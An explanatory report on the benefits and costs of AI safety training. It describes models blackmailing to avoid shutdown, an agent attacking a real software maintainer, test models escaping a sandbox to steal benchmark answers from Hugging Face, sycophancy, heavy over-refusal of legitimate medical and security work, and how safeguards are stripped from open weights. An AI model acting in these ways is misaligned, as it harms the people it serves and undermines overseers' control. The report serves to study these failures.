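For psychosis and mania, the fall is 65% in real use, 89% on the hard tests and 39% according to clinicians. These figures are compatible because the conversations, graders and comparison models differ. But OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to score it automatically, which may inflate the automated results. The clinicians' figures are less prone to this problem and show smaller improvements, even though the comparison was with an older model. Clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable, so the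 scores partly reflect professional opinion.

The estimates from real use are the most relevant but the hardest to check. OpenAI estimates that about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a detector that caught 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others would still raise about 11 false alarms for every message it caught. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Nobody else can repeat the measurement because only OpenAI has the conversations.

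Around the time of the update, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks. It credits the 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm to the improved model and "additional safeguards" together. Someone who downloaded the weights of such a model would get the effects of the training but not the rerouting or the reminders. We can't tell from these figures how much protection would remain.

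OpenAI also doesn't report whether fewer people came to harm, only what the model wrote. It estimates that about 1,500 of every million weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so even a small improvement in how those people fare would matter a great deal.

### Learning the test and learning the principle

A model trained to behave well in familiar situations may still behave badly in new ones. Acting as agents in fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. They suspect that a model without relevant training falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly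 behaved AI. Consistent with that, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues tested Sonnet 4 in scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. On average, it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining the bad option in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a training set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

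These gains were narrow. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can remove the warning sign without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on test-like scenarios.

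Training on advice-giving worked better. In this training set, a user faces an ethical dilemma, perhaps with a chance to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and the model gives thoughtful advice but has no tools and no dilemma of its own. Yet this set matched the larger set of test-like scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and it produced the best overall audit score. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate rose back to 19%.

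Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This method adds text written for the purpose, unlike filtering, which removes dangerous text from the original training data. Training on a large, well-made set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Even adding unused tools to ordinary chat training helped a little, apparently by making the training situations more varied.

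These results are the best published evidence that safety training can carry over to new situations. The comparisons mostly use the same starting model, and the training that worked looks very different from the tests. But the test situations are fictional, Anthropic wrote both the training data and the tests, and most of the experiments used its small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues say their audits cannot rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action. Outsiders can't retrain Claude, but the published method is detailed enough for them to try it on an open-weight model.

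### Whether the effect survives more training

Companies keep training their models for other purposes, which could erase the gains from safety training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the constitution documents survived a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round was also meant to make the model harmless, so it was not a severe test.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied what happens when safety training is followed by training for helpfulness alone. Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion weights, which their developers had already trained for safety. Plaut tested them on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent uses simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate, but the agent can cause harm in how it carries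 them out.

In one task, the user tells the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the four models, guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After Plaut's safety training, it asked the user to confirm the new dose. A test that counted refusals would have missed this difference, since refusing was never the right response.

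All four models did poorly on safety before Plaut trained them. On a scale from 0 to 3, one grader scored them between 1.39 and 1.74 for safety and between 2.17 and 2.69 for helpfulness. Another 15 open-weight models also tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Their developers' safety training may have worked in chats, but it did not make the models careful when they acted as agents.

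Plaut's own training used pairs of transcripts, adjusting each model towards the one with the higher score. To measure how much of the safety gain lasted, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

S_safe is the safety score after safety training only, S_help the score after helpfulness training only, and S_both the score after safety training and then helpfulness training. With invented scores of 2.4, 1.4 and 2.24, respectively, persistence would be (2.24 − 1.4) / (2.4 − 1.4), or 84%. The actual average across the four models was also 84%, with results for single models ranging from 64% to 105%. Plaut attributes values above 100% to chance.

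When the order was reversed, safety training wiped out nearly all of the gain from the earlier helpfulness training. This suggests a less encouraging explanation for the 84%, that Plaut's helpfulness training was weak. Plaut doubts this but has not ruled it out. The models were already fairly helpful, so there may also have been little for that training to change. Across all the training combinations, safer models were less helpful, even though the training data contained examples that scored well on both. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how much the refusals and delays harm users.

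The models trained on half the tasks and were tested on the other half, and a different grader scored the final results, so the models had not just memorised answers. However, the test tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks. This is the easiest of the recent studies to repeat because the models and code are public, although the full set of experiments took about 400 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Its result concerns ordinary further training and does not show that safety training would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

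### A safety-trained agent that attacked a real person

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the filters that Anthropic uses to block cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. With the filters off, restraint depended on the model's own training, much as it would in a downloaded model.

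AISI then replayed the incident with simulated tools. An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

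After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. It still attacked when they let it continue the task, and with all 16 additions it attacked in every run. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate of attacks despite that instruction could be from about 3% to 31%.

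Mythos 5 had evidently learned to recognise the harm and would have scored well on a test made up of questions, but recognising the harm often didn't change what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues call its behaviour "motivated reasoning" because its bad arguments all favoured continuing. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. It made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

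Models other than Mythos 5 also had this problem. Of the seven models in this replay, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The other six often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. For some of them, the size of this mismatch depended on how the researchers worded the question.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else.

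| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
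| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked much less, while OpenAI's newer models attacked more. GPT-5.5 scored zero, but it mostly held back when it expected an attack to fail, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

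Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the improvement in Claude comes from better safety training. The newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that the task was a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so it might attack less often in a real setting.

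The results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are a further reason for caution. Both models almost never delivered malicious code in the 100 challenges, yet often continued the attack in the replay of the original incident. One likely reason is that the replay began with an attack already under way, and a model may be more willing to continue an attack than to start one. If so, their low scores in the challenges are weak evidence of how they would act in the middle of a task that had already gone wrong.

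These results do not show that safety training had no effect, because AISI tested no version of Mythos 5 without it, and such a version might have attacked even more often. The replays do show that a trained model can still act harmfully at a very high rate in a situation its developer did not prepare it for. Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every commercial model since Opus 4.5, according to Kutasov and colleagues, so Mythos 5 was presumably trained with them too. AISI is independent of both developers, which makes its results more credible than in-house ones, but few outsiders could repeat them because AISI had the models' full written reasoning and confidential records of the incident. It is sharing the records with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

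Anthropic's own researchers are also cautious about how far their training carries over. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is expert judgement, not an experiment, but Lindsey can see the company's internal results and has no commercial reason to play them down. The success of the advice-giving data is compatible with this view, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many kinds of training before finding some that carried over, and tested even those in only a limited set of new situations.

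It may also become harder to tell whether models behave better because of safety training or because they have become better at recognising tests. AISI checked whether models suspected a test mainly by looking at what they wrote while working. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a future model could recognise a test and behave well without writing anything that shows why.

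## Do the gains from safety training outweigh its costs?

Nobody has measured enough to prove that the gains from safety training outweigh its downsides. Developers can show that it makes models give fewer harmful answers, but not how many of the prevented answers would have hurt someone. The downsides are easier to measure, and the most obvious one, refusing harmless requests, looks small for recent chat models. Some closed models refused many harmless requests in 2026, but filters seem to have caused most of those refusals, and a downloaded model comes without its developer's filters.

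### Weighing blocked harm against needless refusals

Net benefit is the harm that safety training prevents minus the value it destroys. The earlier formula for harm covers the first half, and the second half has a similar shape:

net benefit = (N × Δc × a × d) − (M × Δr × v)

As before, N is the number of harmful requests, a is the chance that a harmful answer leads to harm, and d is the size of that harm. Δc is how much training lowers the compliance rate. M is the number of harmless requests, Δr is how much training raises the over-refusal rate, and v is the value a user loses per needless refusal.

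Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send a model a million requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Safety training cuts compliance with harmful requests from 60% to 5% and raises refusals of harmless ones from 0.1% to 1%. It then blocks 1,000 × 0.55 = 550 harmful answers and adds 999,000 × 0.009 = 8,991 needless refusals, or about 16 for every harmful answer blocked. If only 1 request in 100,000 is harmful and nothing else changes, training blocks 5.5 harmful answers and adds about 9,000 needless refusals, or about 1,600 for every harmful answer blocked.

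Neither ratio shows whether the training is worthwhile, because a harmful answer may matter far more than a needless refusal. Suppose each needless refusal wastes $2 of the user's time. At 16 needless refusals for each harmful answer blocked, the training is worthwhile if the average blocked answer would have caused more than about $33 of harm. If only 1 in 1,000 of those answers would have led to any harm, the harm in those cases would have to average about $33,000, which is plausible for fraud against a business but not for an insulting joke. At 1,600 to 1, that average would have to be about $3.3 million.

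### Which terms researchers have measured

Researchers have measured compliance and over-refusal on many sets of test prompts. The formula uses the differences in these rates between a safety-trained model and a helpful-only version of it (Δc and Δr), but developers usually publish only the finished model's rates. The share of requests that are harmful is harder to estimate, because only hosts can see real requests and their detectors flag many harmless ones.

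The other three terms are mostly guesswork. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, told ChinaTalk that no part of the US government tracks how attackers are using AI. Saxe argues that officials delayed powerful models in 2026 on the basis of test scores, when they should have looked at how attackers and defenders were using AI. In Saxe's view, defenders were using it to fix tens of thousands of flaws, while attackers still relied mainly on deceiving people and exploiting known bugs. Saxe is recruiting someone to run an organisation that would collect this evidence and so has a stake in calling it scarce, but the data gaps described earlier support the point.

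Published refusal rates give a rough upper limit on how often safety training causes needless refusals. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's own test results, Opus 4.5 responded safely to 99.78% of harmful requests and refused 0.23% of harmless ones. Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% of harmless requests and Opus 4.1 refused 0.13%. The harmless requests concerned sensitive subjects, so the rate for ordinary requests is presumably lower. Even if training caused all of Opus 4.5's needless refusals, replacing the 0.9-point rise in the first invented example with 0.23 points would reduce the number of needless refusals per blocked answer from 16 to about 4.

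Later Claude models still show a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but its size varies. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in a coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more legitimate ones. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. Claude Opus 5 did well on both, with high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, according to Anthropic. All of these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

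### Needless refusals in medicine

Medical questions are a good test for over-refusal, because many mention drugs, poisons or germs and nearly all are legitimate. Most recent models answer them. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four closed models in nine languages and counted only outright refusals that gave no useful information. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o refused the most, at 0.44%, mainly because it refused 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. It refused none in English or German, so an English-only test would have missed these refusals.

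Claude Fable 5 was a major exception when Anthropic released it in June 2026. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with two earlier Claude models and GPT-5, scoring every answer against a fixed key and counting refusals separately from mistakes. The table shows how often three of the models refused questions on the four text-only tests.

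| Test | Questions | Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 12.4% | 0.3% | 0% |
| RareBench (diagnosis of rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% | 0% | 0% |

Fable 5 had the highest accuracy of the four models on MedQA when refusals are excluded (96.6%) and the lowest when they count as errors (79.7%). The refused questions weren't especially hard. Of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed, by refusing or answering wrongly, the other three models all answered the same 215 correctly.

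It is hard to see what harm these refusals prevented. On MedQA, 92% of them were questions from the first stage of the exam, which covers basic science. On RareBench, Okonkwo and colleagues suspected that their prompt, which told the model to act as a clinical decision system, had caused the trouble. They asked the refused questions again in neutral words, and Fable 5 still refused 91% of them. It refused nearly every case from a collection dominated by inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria, but only about half of the cases from one made up mostly of autoimmune diseases in adults. (The paper assigns these last rates to the first prompt, but they add up to the total for the second.)

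Safety training probably had little to do with the 305 refusals on MedXpertQA. Of these, 266 contained no text, which suggests that something stopped the request before the model wrote anything. The other 39 contained clinical reasoning that the system had then blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, using classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. It still sends requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design to a less capable model.

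*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) found much lower refusal rates across 610 mental-health conversations. Fable 5 refused 3, Claude Opus 5 refused 10, and the other 18 models refused none. Claude Opus 5's refusals made up only 1.6% of its conversations, but they were mostly responses to questions about psychiatric medication and to requests from clinicians, who may have the most use for an answer.

A medical model can also be too cautious, or not cautious enough, without refusing to answer. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tested whether models could recognise cancer-treatment recommendations that the evidence only partly supports and that a specialist should review. A model can fail by dismissing a reasonable treatment or by approving it without the necessary caveats. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models counterfactual medical evidence and found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 outputs, even for potentially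 hazardous queries. The false evidence often misled the models. More caution would have helped users in those cases, so cutting refusals to zero is not the right goal even in medicine.

### Needless refusals in computer security

The record is worse in security, because defenders have to discuss attacks to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2%. They refused 43.8% of requests to help make a system harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none of the requests to analyse logs.

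Refusals depended heavily on wording. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of those that did not. Saying that the work was authorised also seemed to increase refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests that said so and 11.6% of the rest. The requests that mentioned authorisation could have been riskier, so Campbell and colleagues reworded them to remove the mention, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to distrust such statements because attackers make them too, which is reasonable but leads to more refusals for honest users.

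The 12.2% overestimates refusals in the usual sense, because Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional. The three models all date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. One of the three, the open-weight model Llama 3.3, refused 6.6% of the requests, compared with 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People who download a model therefore also face refusals caused by its safety training, at least until someone removes that training.

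Filters also complicate the assessment of newer closed models. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but some kinds of work were affected far more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse almost 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, and that the testers behind Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, saw it refuse about 35%. Most users would hardly have noticed the safeguards, while a biologist or a security engineer might have found the model useless for work. The average Δr is a poor guide when most refusals fall on a few users who also have the most to lose.

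### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, needless refusals got in the way of Hugging Face while it was under attack. The company runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, most of them open. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems, stole several credentials and reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face published this account on July 16, before it knew where the agent had come from.

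Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that the attackers were its own models. It had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters it uses in its products and was testing versions less inclined to refuse cyber requests. The models had no direct internet access, but they found an unknown flaw in the software they used to install packages and exploited it to get online. They then identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's solutions, broke in and took them. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI later reported that an internal research model was mainly responsible.

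Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and wanted AI to do most of the work. It first tried leading closed models through their developers' services, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face then downloaded GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers, so no attack data or stolen credentials had to leave the company. It says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

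The closed models evidently did some of the work, which partly corrects many people's reading of the story, that closed models refused to help and a Chinese model saved the day. Hugging Face initially did not name the closed models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a longer account from Hugging Face identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and said that they "refused a large part of that work".

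The evidence for the refusals comes from Hugging Face. Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack, repeats the claim for SANS, a security training organisation, but Hugging Face's team reviewed that post-mortem, so it isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI does confirm that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face also has a business interest in open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has campaigned against restricting them. The claim is still credible, because it fits what outside testers found with Fable 5, and *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a similar case in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both balked at a security review of the writer's own project.

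It is less clear what the case shows about safety training, because Hugging Face blames "guardrails", a word that covers both trained refusals and filters. Delangue also complained that defenders risk having their accounts flagged, which is a result of the host's monitoring rather than safety training. If filters did most of the blocking, Hugging Face could have avoided them by downloading any model, even one with very strict safety training. But GLM-5.2 had also refused none of CAISI's multi-step exploit tasks, so its weak safety training may have helped too.

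David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, went further than Hugging Face did. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without trouble. In the formula, Sacks is arguing that a is close to zero for the closed models, because attackers can use GLM-5.2 instead. That is a good argument only for tasks on which GLM-5.2 is as capable as the closed models. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised having a capable model ready to run before an attack.

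Hugging Face found a substitute quickly, so the refusals probably did little more than delay it, though it hasn't said by how long. They would have done far more harm if no good open-weight model had existed. But the attack came from models whose cyber refusals OpenAI had reduced, so the incident is also an example of the harm that refusals are meant to prevent. It does not show that ordinary safety training would have stopped the attack, because OpenAI did not report running the same test with the refusals intact, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had trained for safety, attacked a real project in the same month.

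OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders fewer restrictions. Anthropic has similar programmes for biology and security. These programmes reduce needless refusals for the people most harmed by them, without loosening the safeguards for everyone. But they help only users who apply before an emergency, and only a model's host can run one, since nobody can check the credentials of people who download a model.

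### Flattery and narrower answers

Refusals are the most visible drawback of safety training, but training on human ratings can also make ordinary answers worse. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five leading chat models of the time all tended to flatter users, for instance by abandoning correct answers when a user objected. It also found that the people whose ratings developers train on were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. They sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one, so models trained on their ratings learn to flatter.

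In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to praise almost anything users said. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Answers can also become more uniform. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared reinforcement learning from human feedback with training a model to imitate good answers. The models trained on feedback handled unfamiliar kinds of request better, but their answers to any one request varied much less. This uniformity does little damage when a question has one right answer, but it matters more when millions of people ask the same model for ideas or opinions.

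There is also evidence of a slant in the opinions models express. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to US opinion poll questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models trained on human feedback came closer to liberal, well-educated people with higher incomes, and matched the public as a whole less well. Those models are old, and developers now test for political bias, so the direction and size of the slant may have changed.

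Training can also make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions differed from its accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on average. After the training that turned it into a chat model, the gap was about 7 points.

Probably only a small part of this should count against safety training. These studies looked at training on human ratings in general, most of which aims to make models helpful. Kirk and colleagues used summaries and ordinary instructions, with little or no safety data. The formula compares against a helpful-only model, which would presumably flatter users too if it learned from the same kind of ratings. Safety training may even reduce flattery, as when OpenAI taught ChatGPT not to agree with delusions. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 flatters users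 much less than Sonnet 4.6, but adds a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, so a model can also overcorrect.

Small changes in quality could still matter more than refusals, because they affect many more answers. In the first invented example, the model answers about 989,000 harmless requests. If safety training made each of those answers 1% less valuable, the loss would equal about 9,890 answers, slightly more than the 8,991 lost to needless refusals. If it made each answer 1% better, the gain would fully offset the loss from refusals. Over-refusal tests would not detect either change.

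### Evidence about what happens to users

The best evidence so far that safety training benefits users is about the quality of the answers they get, and it doesn't show that their lives improved. OpenAI's reviewers preferred safe completions to answers from a model trained to refuse, and the company's estimates suggest that ChatGPT now responds better to people in distress.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to a flattering or a non-flattering version. Those given the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers more highly. The trial did not compare a safety-trained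 model with a helpful-only one, and it measured intentions rather than behavior. But it shows that researchers can study effects on users directly, and that users' ratings are an unreliable measure of those effects.

A developer could fairly easily run a proper trial to measure the value lost to needless refusals among the people most affected by them. It could take vetted nurses or security engineers who have applied for trusted access, admit half of them by lottery, and compare how quickly and how well the two groups do their work. To separate the effect of safety training from that of filters, some participants would have to use a helpful-only model with the same filters as the safety-trained one.

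The benefits are much harder to measure. Researchers can't ethically give a helpful-only model to people who are suicidal, or to people who want to build weapons, to see what they do. They could compare two acceptable versions, for instance by giving an improved model to randomly chosen users a few weeks early and later asking those who agree to take part how they are doing. An independent board would need the power to stop the trial if one group did clearly worse.

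Such a trial would also have to be enormous. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of users who show signs of suicidal planning later come to serious harm, and that better training reduces this to 0.8%. Researchers would need about 35,000 such users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show these signs, so each group would have to be drawn from about 23 million users. Only a few companies have that many users, and no company could use this method to study disasters that may happen once in decades or never.

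### Can very rare disasters justify many refusals?

Anthropic defended its broad block on biology by pointing to the risk of a rare disaster. It said its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that they could not find elsewhere, and that the harm from misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". It knew the block would frustrate many legitimate users and accepted this.

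The formula supports the logic of this argument. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safeguard causes 100 million needless refusals a year at $2 each, and that the disaster it guards against would cost $1 trillion. The refusals cost $200 million a year, so the safeguard is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by more than 0.02 percentage points. Someone who thinks a capable model adds a 1% yearly risk of the disaster, and that the safeguard removes half of that risk, should accept those refusals and many more.

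Someone who thinks the safeguard lowers the risk by 1 in 500,000 should reject the refusals, and no available test can show which of the two estimates is right. The argument shows that a large number of refusals is not in itself a reason to drop a safeguard. It can't show that any particular safeguard does more good than harm, because a large enough imagined disaster would justify refusing everything. Refusals can also cause rare but very serious harm, for example if they delay an important drug or help an attacker escape.

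Comparing a safeguard with the realistic alternatives is more useful. Anthropic says that its narrower classifier still generally catches the biology requests it considers harmful or dual-use. If so, most of the blocks it removed in August had protected nobody, and the case for the broad version depends on the narrower one not being ready in June. Waiting for it would have delayed the model by weeks or months. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* similarly argues that users should compare being sent to an older model 5% of the time with having only the older model, rather than with being sent to it 1% of the time. For most users that is right, as long as the fallback works. Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of a fallback in their tests, where blocked questions went unanswered.

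The argument from rare disasters also depends on the safeguard working against the people who might cause one. A host's filter can keep blocking them, though perhaps imperfectly. But if an attacker can remove the safety training from a downloaded model, the training doesn't lower the risk from that attacker, while everyone who leaves it in place still gets needless refusals.

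## How much safety training lasts once the weights are public?

Very little safety training lasts if someone sets out to remove it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that people who have a model's weights can undo most of its refusals quickly and cheaply. Some recent models have safeguards so weak that people hardly need to remove them. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Anthropic found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to get past. People who modify models for harmless reasons can also weaken the safety training without noticing. Researchers have had more success with protections that don't depend on refusals, though so far only in small models.

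How much danger the removal exposes depends on what the model knows. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, studied models from two families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights. They multiplied each model's compliance rate on dangerous requests (c) by its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions about related subjects (k), and compared the results with and without safeguards:

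safety gap = (c × k without safeguards) − (c × k with safeguards)

The gap was wider for larger models, but this doesn't mean that they are easier to modify. In an invented example, removing the safeguards raises two models' compliance rates from 10% to 90%. If the small model answers 40% of the questions correctly and the large one 80%, multiplying each model's accuracy by the rise in compliance gives gaps of 0.32 and 0.64. The difference comes entirely from accuracy. The measure is crude because guessing alone gets 25% on questions with four options, and answering factual questions is not the same as being able to build a weapon. Still, a developer that tests only the version it releases will miss the whole gap, which will widen as its models improve.

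### Losing safety by accident

Companies often fine-tune an open-weight model, giving it a short round of extra training to suit it to their own work. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects safety. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two public sets of about 14,600 ordinary instructions and answers, neither of which included safety-related questions. They repeated each run five times with a different random seed, a number that sets the chance details of training, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. Altogether they tested 150 fine-tuned copies on 440 unsafe requests.

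Fine-tuning on these ordinary instructions substantially raised the compliance rate in every case, but the size of the increase was unstable. In the most extreme case, copies of Llama that differed only in their random seed fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the requests. A researcher testing a new protective method on one copy could therefore mistake a 9-point difference due to chance for an improvement.

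Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, and it lost far less of its safety training. The loss therefore seems to come mostly from the new content or format of the answers, rather than from fine-tuning itself. This may help explain why most of the safety gain in Plaut's experiments survived later training for helpfulness, since both rounds of training used the same kind of tasks.

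Accidental loss matters a great deal for the claim that safety training helps ordinary users. Users of an app built on an open-weight model may get much less protection than the original developer's test results suggest, and Fraser and colleagues think that most well-meaning app makers don't know this. They could check fairly easily by repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning, preferably on several copies.

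### Refusals that are meant to resist removal

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's safeguards survive later changes to the weights, while keeping the model useful and easy to adapt for harmless work. Many versions simulate attempts to remove the safeguards during training and adjust the weights so that the safeguards hold. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removal too much trouble for most people.

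Early results looked promising. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method called TAR as the first to withstand the rigorous tests it used. But such claims have repeatedly shrunk when other people ran the tests. According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile retraining, while outside testers have found that even the best hold for only several hundred steps. (A step usually covers several examples, so the contrast is less stark than it sounds.)

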